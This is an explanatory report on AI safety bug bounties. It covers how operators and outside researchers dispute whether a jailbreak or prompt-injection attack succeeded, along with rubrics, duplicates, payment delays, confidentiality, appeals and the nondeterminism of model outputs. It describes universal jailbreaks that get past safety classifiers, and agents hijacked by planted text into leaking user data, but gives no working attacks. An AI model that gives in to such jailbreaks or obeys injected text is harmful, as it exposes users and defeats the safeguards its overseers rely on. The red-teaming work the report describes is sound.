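# Disputes and payment delays in AI safety bug bounties: how operators and outside researchers settle whether an attack succeeded

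## How an AI safety bounty works and where disagreements arise

In an AI safety bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who show that its AI system will behave harmfully under some input or that the system's safeguards fail. The company is called the operator, and the outside person or team that submits a report and claims the reward is called the researcher. Reports and payments usually pass through a platform, a firm such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that hosts programmes for many operators. Researchers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get a model to give an answer its safeguards should block. For the big prizes, operators want a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a whole set of forbidden questions that the operator chooses.

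Bounties come from software security, where GitHub, for example, has run a programme since January 2014. They did not fit AI safety well at first. OpenAI (2023) announced a bounty on 11 April of that year, with Bugcrowd managing submissions and rewards from $200 to $20,000, but it covered only security flaws. On the programme's page, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks, saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and sent anyone who found one to an unpaid feedback form. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the same wording that week, so the exclusion dates from the launch.

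Paid hunting for universal jailbreaks began in August 2024 with Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The company had already run an invite-only bounty for model safety issues through HackerOne. It now offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard system it had not yet released. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. This avoided OpenAI's objection, because the operator could judge an attack by a set test without anyone having to find and fix a discrete bug. OpenAI adopted much the same format in July 2025, with a ten-question challenge described in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

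The top rewards have since risen to $35,000 in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and $50,000 at OpenAI (2026). Both are still well below the maximum for software flaws, which OpenAI has raised to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### One report, from submission to appeal

Suppose an operator runs a chatbot for a public library and forbids it from revealing the endings of detective novels. The operator picks ten novels and offers a prize for a single prompt that makes the bot reveal all ten endings. A researcher who thinks she has found one decides what to put in her report and whether to dispute the outcome. The operator controls nearly every step in between, though platform staff often do some of the early checking.

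To take part in a private programme, a researcher must first apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. She then submits a report that describes her method, includes the transcripts and names the model she used. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name, or leave further details to free text. Developers told the team that they also need to know the version and the access route (website, programming interface, or a product built by someone else). If she leaves those out, the operator may test a different system from the one she broke.

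The operator then acknowledges the report, which confirms only that somebody has seen it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days in its security bounty, which is separate from its jailbreak programme.

Triage is the first check of a report for scope, completeness, novelty and likely validity. On a managed programme, platform staff do this. In HackerOne's *The View from the Other Side*, one of the company's analysts describes removing duplicate and inapplicable reports and passing the rest to the operator. Some operators do their own triage, such as GitHub, whose bounty team reviews every submission.

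A researcher could easily take "triaged" to mean "accepted", and Bugcrowd describes the term differently to operators and researchers. *Assigning Submission Statuses*, written for operators, defines a triaged report as one that a Bugcrowd engineer has confirmed as valid and unique. *Understanding substates*, written for researchers, describes it as one that "may be valid" and needs another review. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, an operator can still change the state and severity of a report after HackerOne's own staff have validated it, and in rare cases a triaged report later becomes a duplicate.

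The operator then tries to reproduce the reported behaviour by following the report. This can repeat work the platform has already done. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for example, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation. If the attempt fails, the operator usually asks for more information. HackerOne automatically closes reports that remain in this "awaiting information" state for more than 30 days.

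The library bot's bounty has a further stage, grading, which most software reports do not need. A grader, either a person or a program, applies a rubric, or written list of criteria, to decide whether each of the ten answers counts as a success. Anthropic's internal rubric measures how detailed and accurate the answers are. The operator therefore writes the questions, owns the model and grades the answers.

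The operator also decides the reward, and payment follows. A platform may supply a starting point, such as Bugcrowd's standard severity ratings, but OpenAI reserves the right to change both the rating and the reward in its security programme. It promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades an issue.

If the researcher disagrees, she normally appeals first by replying to the same people in the same report thread. GitLab's support staff do not offer a second review and answer anyone who brings them a dispute with a template, *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*. She may be able to ask for mediation, in which the platform reviews the dispute and can urge a result but not normally impose one. Arbitration is stronger because both sides agree to accept an outside party's decision as binding. Going public is risky. Anthropic's jailbreak programme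 forbids participants to disclose even a resolved jailbreak without its consent. OpenAI's security programme offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, but withdraws it from anyone who uses threats to get a response.

Much of this sequence comes from documents that the platforms wrote with software in mind. How closely the private jailbreak programmes follow it must be partly inferred, because their participants have signed those agreements.

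### Slow to decide, or slow to pay

When a researcher complains that an operator "hasn't paid", the operator may not have decided whether the jailbreak worked, or it may have agreed that it did but not sent the money. In the first case the researcher has a claim that might fail, and in the second she is closer to being a creditor.

HackerOne publishes separate measures that roughly match this split. "Time to triage" runs from submission until the report is triaged, and "time to bounty" runs from triage until payment. The platform allows at most five business days for a first response and ten for triage, and may stop a programme from receiving new reports if it misses these limits. It recommends payment within one business day of triage but sets no maximum.

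These measures fit jailbreak reports badly, though. If the operator grades the answers after triage, "time to bounty" includes the hardest part of the decision, and a long figure wouldn't show whether the operator was still arguing about the rubric or just delaying payment. The way the clocks run also favors operators. HackerOne pauses them whenever the operator is waiting for the researcher, and HackerOne's *Bug bounty maturity framework* includes sample wording that starts the triage clock only once the operator has enough information to reproduce the issue. A report submitted two months ago could therefore show only a week of elapsed time.

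Bugcrowd expects triage to take under seven business days on average and encourages operators to decide on a report's final status within 14 days after that.

Late payment after acceptance can be a matter of policy. GitHub's stated practice was to pay for flaws of medium severity and above only after its engineers had fixed them, and it warned researchers that this could take longer than they expected. That practice may have changed, since GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 (Hale 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The platform Cantina lets a client confirm a finding before setting an amount, which may follow a few days later (*What do finding statuses mean on bug bounties?*). Paying only after a fix would be a poor rule for jailbreaks. If OpenAI was right in 2023 that model safety issues often need substantial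 research, a researcher could wait a very long time to be paid.

### Five separate disagreements

In the library bot example, the operator has turned the researcher down or offered her less than she hoped. Even if everyone is acting honestly, they could be disagreeing about five different things.

The operator and the researcher may disagree about whether the behaviour happened. The researcher has a transcript in which the bot names the murderer, but the operator's staff enter the same prompt ten times and get ten refusals. Her transcript could still be genuine, because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and the operator may have updated the safeguards since she recorded it. One way to handle this is to set a minimum success rate, so that the parties argue about a count instead of a screenshot. OpenAI's public safety bounty does this for one class of attack,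 where the behaviour must reproduce at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026).

The operator and the researcher may also agree on what the bot wrote but disagree about whether it was bad enough to count. If the bot is forbidden to reveal the culprit in a mystery novel, "Somebody in the household did it, for the inheritance" spoils the book for most readers, but the operator can reply that the bot never gave a name. A harder case is when the bot confidently names the wrong person, because that looks like a successful attack to anyone who hasn't read the book. With real forbidden questions, the grader needs expert knowledge to spot such an error, and the researcher may not have it.

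Scope disputes are about whether a finding falls within the programme's rules. A finding outside them can be real and harmful but earn no bounty. The researcher's prompt might work on a stage play when the rules cover only novels, or she might have used the phone app when the rules named the desktop version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was similarly narrow, covering the model in only one desktop product. Scope can be hard to understand even for a careful reader. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Google, which defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme.

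Novelty is where I would expect — 

the researcher might say — to be caught out, since confidentiality rules can stop other participants from telling her what they have sent in. A duplicate is a report of a flaw that somebody has already reported or that the operator already knew about, and it normally earns nothing. Say her prompt asks the bot to play a retired bookseller, and last week another researcher asked it to play a retired librarian. Is that one flaw or two? Software has a rough test for this. HackerOne allows the duplicate label when a single fix resolves several reports, and Cantina looks for the same root cause and the same realistic attack path. A model offers no line of code to point at, so the operator has to decide how alike two tricks must be. If the operator says it knew already, the researcher needs some evidence of that, and Bugcrowd does require operators to supply a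 record of any known issue they tracked elsewhere.

The last disagreement is over how much to pay for a partial success. Both sides accept that the prompt works on eight novels out of ten. The researcher thinks that deserves most of the prize, but the operator offers a token sum because the challenge required all ten. In its GPT-5.5 programme, OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person to clear all five questions and kept discretion over smaller awards for partial wins. Anthropic uses a sliding scale, which makes the payout drop less sharply for a near miss but gives the two sides more points to argue over.

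Researchers often can't tell from a rejection label which of these arguments they have lost. On HackerOne, "informative" can mean that the report is out of scope, that the issue is already known, or that the operator has accepted the risk. Bugcrowd's guide for operators lists its similar "informational" status under accepted reports, while its guide for researchers lists it under rejected ones. A researcher can't answer an objection about scope with more transcripts, so a vague label wastes both sides' time.

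### Why software flaws are usually easier to settle

In a typical software flaw, a tester logs in to a website as one customer and can read another customer's private messages. This crosses a defined boundary, and anyone with two test accounts can confirm it by repeating the steps, without judging what the messages said. Decisions on reports like this can be very fast. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*, found that on the first day of OpenAI's security bounty, the average time to confirm or reject a report was about two hours.

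Jailbreak reports are hard to judge because the result varies between runs and somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, call a report of a model flaw a scientific argument, which makes judging one a kind of peer review. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, say that the impact of a machine-learning flaw is complex to evaluate and that the disclosure system developed for software has no precedents for it.

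Software bugs can be hard to reproduce too. Some appear only when two requests arrive at nearly the same instant, and a tester may need hundreds of attempts to trigger one. The *Reports Handbook* from Trustline, a software bounty platform, lists "not consistently reproducible" among the reasons to close a report without action. Software bounty operators and researchers also fight about money. In *AMD Refuses To Pay A $10,000 Bug Bounty*, Sayers (2026) reported in June that the chip maker had refused to pay for a flaw in its software that he said could have caused serious damage.

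Some AI reports fall between the two types. In a prompt injection attack, text planted by an outsider hijacks somebody's AI agent, for example to make it leak the user's private data. Whether the data left the account is a question of fact, much as with the private messages, so a grader needs no rubric. But the agent may follow the planted text on one attempt and ignore it on the next, and OpenAI wrote its 50% rule for this class of attack.

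## What the programmes' written rules promise

When OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it published this rule for hijacked agents: "The behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time." Few AI bounty rules are as exact, but OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts are needed or whether its own staff or the researcher must make them. If the researcher succeeds in six of ten attempts and OpenAI succeeds in four of ten, chance alone could explain the difference.

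The threshold covers only that kind of attack. For harmful agent actions that aren't on its list, OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm" and sets no percentage.

### What counts as a success

The private jailbreak programmes set strict conditions for how an attack must work but leave the operator to judge whether the answers count as a success. In the April 2026 terms of its Bio Bounty, OpenAI asked for one prompt that gets the model to answer all five of its biology questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. If the library bot's operator used the same rule, a prompt that spoiled all ten novels would still fail if a filter flagged the conversation. OpenAI doesn't publicly define a successful answer. When it turned the Bio Bounty into an ongoing private programme in July, it described the task only as "our predefined biosafety challenge", so outsiders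 can't tell whether it still uses the five-question format, though accepted researchers presumably find out after they sign.

Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that "reliably elicits policy-violating responses" whatever the question, and it wants attacks that extract highly specific information about biological threats. It has not published a numerical threshold for "reliably". The attack must also get past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models. Accepted researchers get free access to a model alias, a name that leads to the newest model and its current filters, so they don't waste time on an outdated system. However, the system behind the alias can change after a researcher records her transcripts and before Anthropic tries to reproduce them, so she would do well to note the date and time of every run.

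Before submitting, a researcher can estimate her score more easily at 0DIN, a Mozilla bounty that buys reports on other companies' models, than at Anthropic. 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others in June 2026. 0DIN's *Bug Bounty Program QuickStart Guide* includes standard tests with pass marks of 70% or 80%. These percentages score the content of an answer, not how often the attack works. A jailbreak that passes is only "probably valid", so the tests give a rough estimate. Anthropic's rubric is internal, so she has to guess how a grader would mark her transcript. There may be a good reason to keep it internal, since people could write to a published rubric and collect points for answers of little use to an attacker.

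Microsoft and Google avoid much of this difficulty by paying for attacks that damage somebody's account or data, rather than for what a model writes. To qualify under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised on 20 October 2026, a flaw must be of at least moderate severity and reproduce on the latest version of the product. Microsoft excludes content-related issues and prompt injections with no security impact on users other than the attacker.

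Google opened a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. Its most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Press accounts differ on whether the programme covers prompt injection. TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks. Both are probably partly right. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists rogue actions and theft of sensitive data as qualifying issues, which suggests that Google pays for an injection that leads to one of those, but not for one that only makes the model write something bad.

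### Why most vendors exclude jailbreaks

Most vendors that mention jailbreaks in their rules refuse to pay for them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for any way to report a flaw to 264 companies drawn from the analyst firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and security.txt files (a standard place for a website to give its security contact), and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%).

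The researchers collected the written policies of the other 168 companies and sorted the text by topic. Only 48 policies mentioned AI flaws, and the team coded each passage in those 48. To check the coding, two of them separately coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect).

Only 11 vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of them treated jailbreaks as eligible. Harmful output was in scope in 10 mentions and out of scope in 12. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all 9 mentions.

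Piao and colleagues also recorded the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. Eight vendors wanted more evidence of impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they couldn't fix the problem directly.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review from late 2024, gives a fuller explanation. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so Google found its harm hard to assess. Google also had no good way to tell which jailbreaks were duplicates, a problem for a programme that pays whoever reports first. It added that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them might be infeasible. Its staff had trouble reproducing AI reports in general. Sometimes, even with a well-written report and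 a clear video, they couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the behaviour appeared only once in a hundred tries.

The universal jailbreak format deals with some of these objections. A fixed set of dangerous questions defines in advance which harm the operator cares about, and an operator that is buying evidence about its safeguards doesn't need to believe it can fix every vulnerability. Duplicates are still a problem. Anthropic pays for "novel" jailbreaks but publishes no test of novelty. OpenAI's April rule, which reserved the full prize for the first success, is much easier to apply, but a researcher who finds a completely different attack a day later has no firm claim to any payment.

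OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty and directs interested researchers to the private campaigns. It will consider other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition repeats its 2023 objection, because few jailbreaks have a discrete fix. OpenAI also doesn't want reports of getting a model to use rude language or to repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine, for example.

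Anthropic has a similar division. It excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks people to email them in with enough detail to replicate the issue. Its security rules offer no reward for these emails. Under the same rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of potential vulnerabilities within three business days, but it is unclear whether this promise covers jailbreak emails.

Piao and colleagues followed policy changes only up to August 2025, so their survey's counts are getting old. They also couldn't measure private programmes, so they classed OpenAI as a company that takes AI reports through an unpaid side channel, although it had announced its private jailbreak challenge that July. But Google and OpenAI have since opened public programmes that exclude jailbreaks, so the general pattern has held at two of the largest vendors.

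### Who decides, and how much the operator pays

Anthropic has the broadest discretion clause. It pays only for jailbreaks that reveal substantial amounts of harmful information "based on our sole criteria and discretion". This wording lets Anthropic both set the standard and decide whether a report meets it, and Anthropic doesn't promise to disclose the standard.

The other operators also keep the decision for themselves. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated on 20 November 2026, make the company's bounty decisions "final and binding". A 2025 version of Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* leaves the final amount to the discretion of a reward panel. 0DIN also calls its bounties discretionary. Because 0DIN doesn't own the models, it has no product to defend when it judges a report, but as the buyer it saves money when it rejects one.

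OpenAI's safety programme runs on Bugcrowd, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. However, OpenAI's own safety and security teams triage the reports, and OpenAI may move a report between its public safety and security programmes. A move could greatly change the reward. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gave a maximum of $7,500 for safety findings, when the security maximum was $100,000.

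OpenAI's public terms for partial success have become vaguer while its top prize has grown. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped the second prize. In July, it raised the main reward to $50,000 and left smaller awards at its discretion, so a team that needs several prompts to clear every question no longer has a published sum to claim.

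Anthropic pays on a sliding scale up to $35,000 and publishes no minimum for a jailbreak it accepts, so a small award would be consistent with its public terms.

Of the programmes compared here, Microsoft publishes the most detailed prices. It pays $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw in Copilot if the report is complete and $3,000 if it isn't, and the same 90% cut applies to every type of flaw in its price table. Since October 2026 the award section has referred to a separate page of requirements for a complete report, which researchers can check their reports against before submitting them.

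Microsoft is less clear about flaws it already knew of. Its eligibility conditions require a vulnerability that nobody had reported and that the company didn't otherwise know about. But Microsoft contradicts this in the FAQ on the same page, where it says the first eligible outside report can still earn an award if Microsoft knows about the issue internally but hasn't released a fix. The Copilot rules also exclude categories of flaw for which Microsoft is already looking into broad mitigations. A researcher who loses a bounty on these grounds could reasonably ask which rule Microsoft applied.

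0DIN does more than the others to settle scope and price early. In its terms of 2 October 2026, it recommends that researchers first send an abstract naming the affected model and broadly describing the finding. It promises to tell them within three business days whether the finding is in scope and roughly what it might pay, before they decide whether to hand over the details. This is a good idea, and other operators could probably copy it easily for scope questions.

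An advance quote is useful partly because 0DIN's published prices are not quite consistent. The October terms give a range of $500 to $15,000 and rate guardrail jailbreaks anywhere from low to high severity, which could mean up to $5,000. The June price list offered $500 to $1,000 for a guardrail jailbreak and $100 for extracting a model's hidden instructions. 0DIN's jailbreak prices are a small fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI offer, but it doesn't require a single method that works on a whole set of questions.

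0DIN also has an unusual rule for duplicate reports. If several people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, 0DIN divides the bounty among them and pays extra for the better report. For a low-severity flaw, the first person gets the full amount, the second gets half and the third gets 20%. Under its security bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first report it can fully reproduce. Microsoft pays the first eligible reporter but may give a later one a smaller sum for new information. Under 0DIN's rule, a researcher who comes second by a few hours loses about half the bounty instead of all of it, so researchers have less reason to fight over who was first.

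### Promises about time

Piao and colleagues found response commitments in 65% of the policies that mention AI and in 31% of the others. Vendors that mention AI tend to have fuller policies in general (67% offer some form of safe harbour, against 18% of the rest), so the gap probably has little to do with AI itself. The commitments range from a fixed "within 90 days" to a promise to reply as soon as possible.

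A commitment to respond is much weaker than a payment deadline. An operator that promises to answer within three business days can keep that promise by acknowledging the report, then spend six months debating the rubric internally. Even with a firm date for the decision, the researcher wouldn't know when the money would arrive.

The operators' public terms treat these steps as follows.

| Programme | First response | Decision | Payment |
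|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | No public deadline | No public deadline | No public deadline |
| Anthropic, security | Acknowledgement within three business days | Best efforts to finish promptly | No public deadline |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | No public deadline | No public deadline | No public deadline |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
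| Microsoft | Confirmation email, no time given | Typically two weeks | Every second business day through its payment partner, or one to three months through its own system |
| 0DIN | Three business days for an abstract | Aims to validate within two weeks | Within 30 days of a contractual agreement |

The private agreements for Anthropic and OpenAI's Bio Bounty could include promises about timing that fill these gaps. Anthropic's jailbreak programme also runs through HackerOne, so the platform's own time limits for response and triage may apply.

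0DIN comes closest to setting a payment deadline. But its 30-day payment period begins only when 0DIN and the researcher reach a contractual agreement, and the terms don't limit how long that can take. If 0DIN needs more than two weeks to validate a complex report, it promises only to tell the researcher early on.

Microsoft estimates in one answer that a review typically takes two weeks, and in another that it takes 14 business days, which is nearly three weeks. Its code of conduct says that it aims to communicate promptly but doesn't guarantee any response time. Microsoft's payment figures show that the choice of payment method alone can delay an accepted bounty by months. Microsoft recommends that all researchers take payment through Intigriti, a bounty platform that handles only the money and doesn't see the reports.

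Microsoft's firm deadlines apply to the researcher. She must return her tax forms within 30 days of learning that the company has validated her report, or she may lose the payment. She also loses her eligibility for the bounty if she imposes a service-level agreement (a commitment to respond or act within a set time) or a timeline for a fix. Microsoft allows good-faith requests for clarification, so she may still ask about her case through the official portal, as long as she doesn't phrase the question as an ultimatum.

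### What researchers may say in public

Anthropic's confidentiality rules allow participants to reveal that the jailbreak programme exists and that they take part in it. Without express permission, they may not disclose the questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models, the names of other participants or any other information about the programme. The public page gives no end date for these restrictions.

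In its April 2026 terms, OpenAI extended the Bio Bounty's non-disclosure agreement to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Because the agreement covers communications, a researcher who thinks OpenAI graded her unfairly can't publish the message explaining the decision, even if she removes every detail of the attack. This weakens her bargaining position and keeps other researchers from learning from her case how OpenAI applies its rules.

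Microsoft requires researchers to keep their reports confidential until it has fixed the flaw. They may then describe their work in general terms, but must wait another 30 days before publishing exploit code or other details that would help an attacker. If they break these rules, Microsoft can demand the bounty back.

Google wrote in its 2024 review that "we buy bugs, not silence". It asked researchers for reasonable notice before publication and paid only if they allowed time for a fix, but said it didn't try to control which issues they disclosed or how. This was easier to promise because Google wasn't buying jailbreaks. A published jailbreak might work on other models or on the next version of the same one, whereas a flaw that one patch can close is safe to describe once it's fixed.

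0DIN does buy jailbreaks, and its rule gives a rejected researcher more freedom. It requires confidentiality during the two-week validation period and extends it until public disclosure only if the two sides reach a contract. A researcher 0DIN turns down therefore seems free to publish the finding or take it elsewhere. The terms are unclear about what happens if validation takes longer than two weeks. Once there is a contract, 0DIN alone decides when the flaw no longer materially affects models, at which point it can publish the details.

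The confidentiality rules restrict researchers more than operators. Anthropic may use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation to Participant". Microsoft takes a perpetual, royalty-free licence to each submission and warns that it doesn't guarantee compensation. Both clauses cover every submission, whether or not it earns a bounty. An operator could therefore reject a jailbreak as insufficiently detailed and still use the transcripts to train better filters. This may not be dishonest, since an operator can learn from a failed attempt, but the researcher would understandably feel cheated.

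### Asking for another decision

Among the public terms compared here, only Microsoft's include a formal appeal. A researcher who thinks Microsoft got the severity, eligibility or amount wrong can request one re-review within 30 days. She must submit a written explanation, along with any new information, through the Microsoft Security Response Center's portal. The same centre then makes the final decision. Microsoft doesn't say that a different person will review the case.

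After a researcher has contested a decision once, Microsoft may ignore further requests to reopen the case. It treats repeated aggressive or demanding messages as harassment and forbids researchers to pressure its employees or executives outside the official channels. Elsewhere on the same page, Microsoft says that its bounty team is always happy to take a second look if new information changes the assessment of a case. A researcher who has better evidence, rather than just a disagreement, can therefore probably get more than the one attempt that the code of conduct suggests.

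Microsoft's terms also provide for arbitration if the researcher lives in the United States. The two sides must first try to settle the dispute informally for 60 days. Either can then take it to the American Arbitration Association, a private body that supplies neutral arbitrators, and Microsoft pays the fees in disputes of up to $75,000. The researcher can go to a small claims court instead. Either way, she must file her claim within one year of when she first could.

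This looks like the outside judge that the other programmes lack, but Microsoft also limits what anyone can recover in connection with the programme to $100 in direct damages, as far as the law allows. A researcher who believes that Microsoft owes her $30,000 for a Copilot flaw could therefore get a hearing at the company's expense and still have trouble getting the money. She might argue that an unpaid bounty is a debt and not damages, and Microsoft could answer that she had accepted its bounty decisions as final, but the terms don't settle the point.

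The cap has one exception that favours the researcher. If she turns down Microsoft's last written settlement offer and the arbitrator then awards her more than that offer, Microsoft must pay at least $1,000 plus reasonable legal fees. An award of $100 after an offer of $50 would therefore bring her at least $1,000, ten times the cap. This gives Microsoft some reason to make a sensible offer in a small dispute, but it does little for someone who is owed a large bounty.

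The public terms of Anthropic's jailbreak programme, OpenAI's Bio Bounty and 0DIN contain no appeal procedure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's private agreements with participants could contain one, and Anthropic participants may also be able to ask HackerOne to mediate. 0DIN offers an email address for questions about its decisions, but it runs its own submission portal, so participants have no separate platform to complain to.

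An appeal can also depend on which version of the rules applies, because operators revise them often. Anthropic promises in its security bounty that vulnerabilities disclosed before an update stay under the policy in force at the time, but it makes no such promise on its jailbreak page. Microsoft may change its terms or cancel the programme at any time, and anyone who takes part after a change accepts the new version. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-5.5 bounty in July 2026, it kept that model in scope until the original end date of 27 July and paid the higher reward rate for it until then, so researchers partway through an attack did not lose out.

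## Reproducing an attack when the model's answers vary

The system under test may change between submission and appeal, even if the programme's rules stay the same. It can also answer the same prompt differently without any changes. If an operator replays a researcher's prompt and gets a refusal, that alone is weak evidence that the attack never worked.

### Why the same prompt can fail the second time

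A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this randomness changes whether a model refuses. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one verdict (refusal, partial help or full compliance). For one of the models, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Larsen used plain requests instead of jailbreaks,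 and the models were much smaller than the ones operators pay people to attack, so the exact figures may not apply to bounties.

Temperature zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at that setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the main cause. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

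The lab sent one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. An operator could replay reports on a server set up this way, though it would run more slowly. These replays would be a poor way to measure a success rate, because an attack that works 40% of the time in the live product might fail on every identical replay.

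Small differences can also arise without other people's traffic. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, and reusing stored work from an earlier prompt could still change the answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise has a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise therefore probably matters most for borderline attacks, which are also likely to be disputed.

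The verdict often stays the same when the wording of an answer changes. At temperature zero, the text from one of Larsen's models varied for 82% of the requests, but the verdict varied for only 9%. Some of the changes in verdict came from the grader, also a language model, which gave different labels to identical text for nine requests.

The operator may also have failed to repeat everything the researcher did. Before asking the library bot for the ending, she might have chatted with it about bookselling for ten minutes, saved a preference in her account or switched on web search. A tester who pastes only her last message into a new account does not reproduce those conditions.

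*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what a provider can change around a model without changing the model itself, including the system prompt, the filters, the tools it may use and the routing that decides which model gets a request. Microsoft's Azure service also applies a content filter by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a jailbreak could work through one service and fail through the other.

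Abraham and Bucknall define a "silent update" as a change that affects behaviour but is not publicly disclosed. They scored nine AI providers on what outsiders can find out, with one person scoring and another checking the evidence. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering them was the one in its published safety tests. Seven also ran a consumer chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated model version the chatbot used. A researcher who records the model name shown on her screen may therefore not know which version she attacked.

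### How a slow review loses the evidence

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues give some idea of how often deployed systems change in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour for more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) and checked whether the first token's probabilities had shifted. At one host, Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a 60-day review has about a 30% chance of including at least one change. At another host, Chutes, the rate was 0.8 per endpoint per year, so the chance is about 12%.

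These are rough guides to what happens in a jailbreak bounty, because the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and many of the changes might not affect an attack. But an operator collecting jailbreaks has a strong reason to keep adjusting its filters, and Chauvin and colleagues mention new jailbreaks as one reason a provider might modify a model. A filter update that follows one report could easily block a different attack still in the queue, and the operator would then truthfully tell the second researcher that it couldn't reproduce her result.

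The best protection is a frozen copy of the system as it was when the researcher attacked it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version of a model by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available. A bounty operator would also have to freeze the filters and standing instructions, which is more work but doesn't look impossible. Without a frozen copy, the operator and the researcher have to rely on records.

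| Record | Who can keep it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and access route | Researcher, but often only the operator knows the exact version | Whether the operator replayed the same system |
| Time of every run, with time zone | Both | Whether an update came between the attack and the replay |
| Full transcript from the first message, with files and tool results | Researcher | Whether earlier messages did part of the work |
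| Temperature, mode, tools, saved preferences and location | Researcher, where the product shows them | Whether the replay used the same conditions |
| Every attempt, including failures | Researcher, and the operator's logs can confirm the count | How often the attack works |
| Server logs and filter decisions | Operator | Whether the transcript is genuine and what the filters did |

Location is on the list because developers told Longpre and colleagues that local laws can make it relevant. Some interfaces offer two more useful items. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets users set a seed, a number that controls the random choices, and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes to the system. Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same answer, because the system may have changed.

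A researcher could also monitor the system for changes herself, if the programme's rules allow it. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of their hourly check at 14 cents a year for a model priced like GPT-4.1, but the check works only where the provider reveals token probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only ordinary output. Detecting a change wouldn't prove that her attack had worked, but it would make a failed replay much weaker evidence against her.

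The server logs are the most valuable record, because a researcher could edit a transcript. If the logs show that the bot named the murderer on 3 March, failed replays in May don't disprove it. The operator should save the logs on the day the report arrives, before they are routinely deleted.

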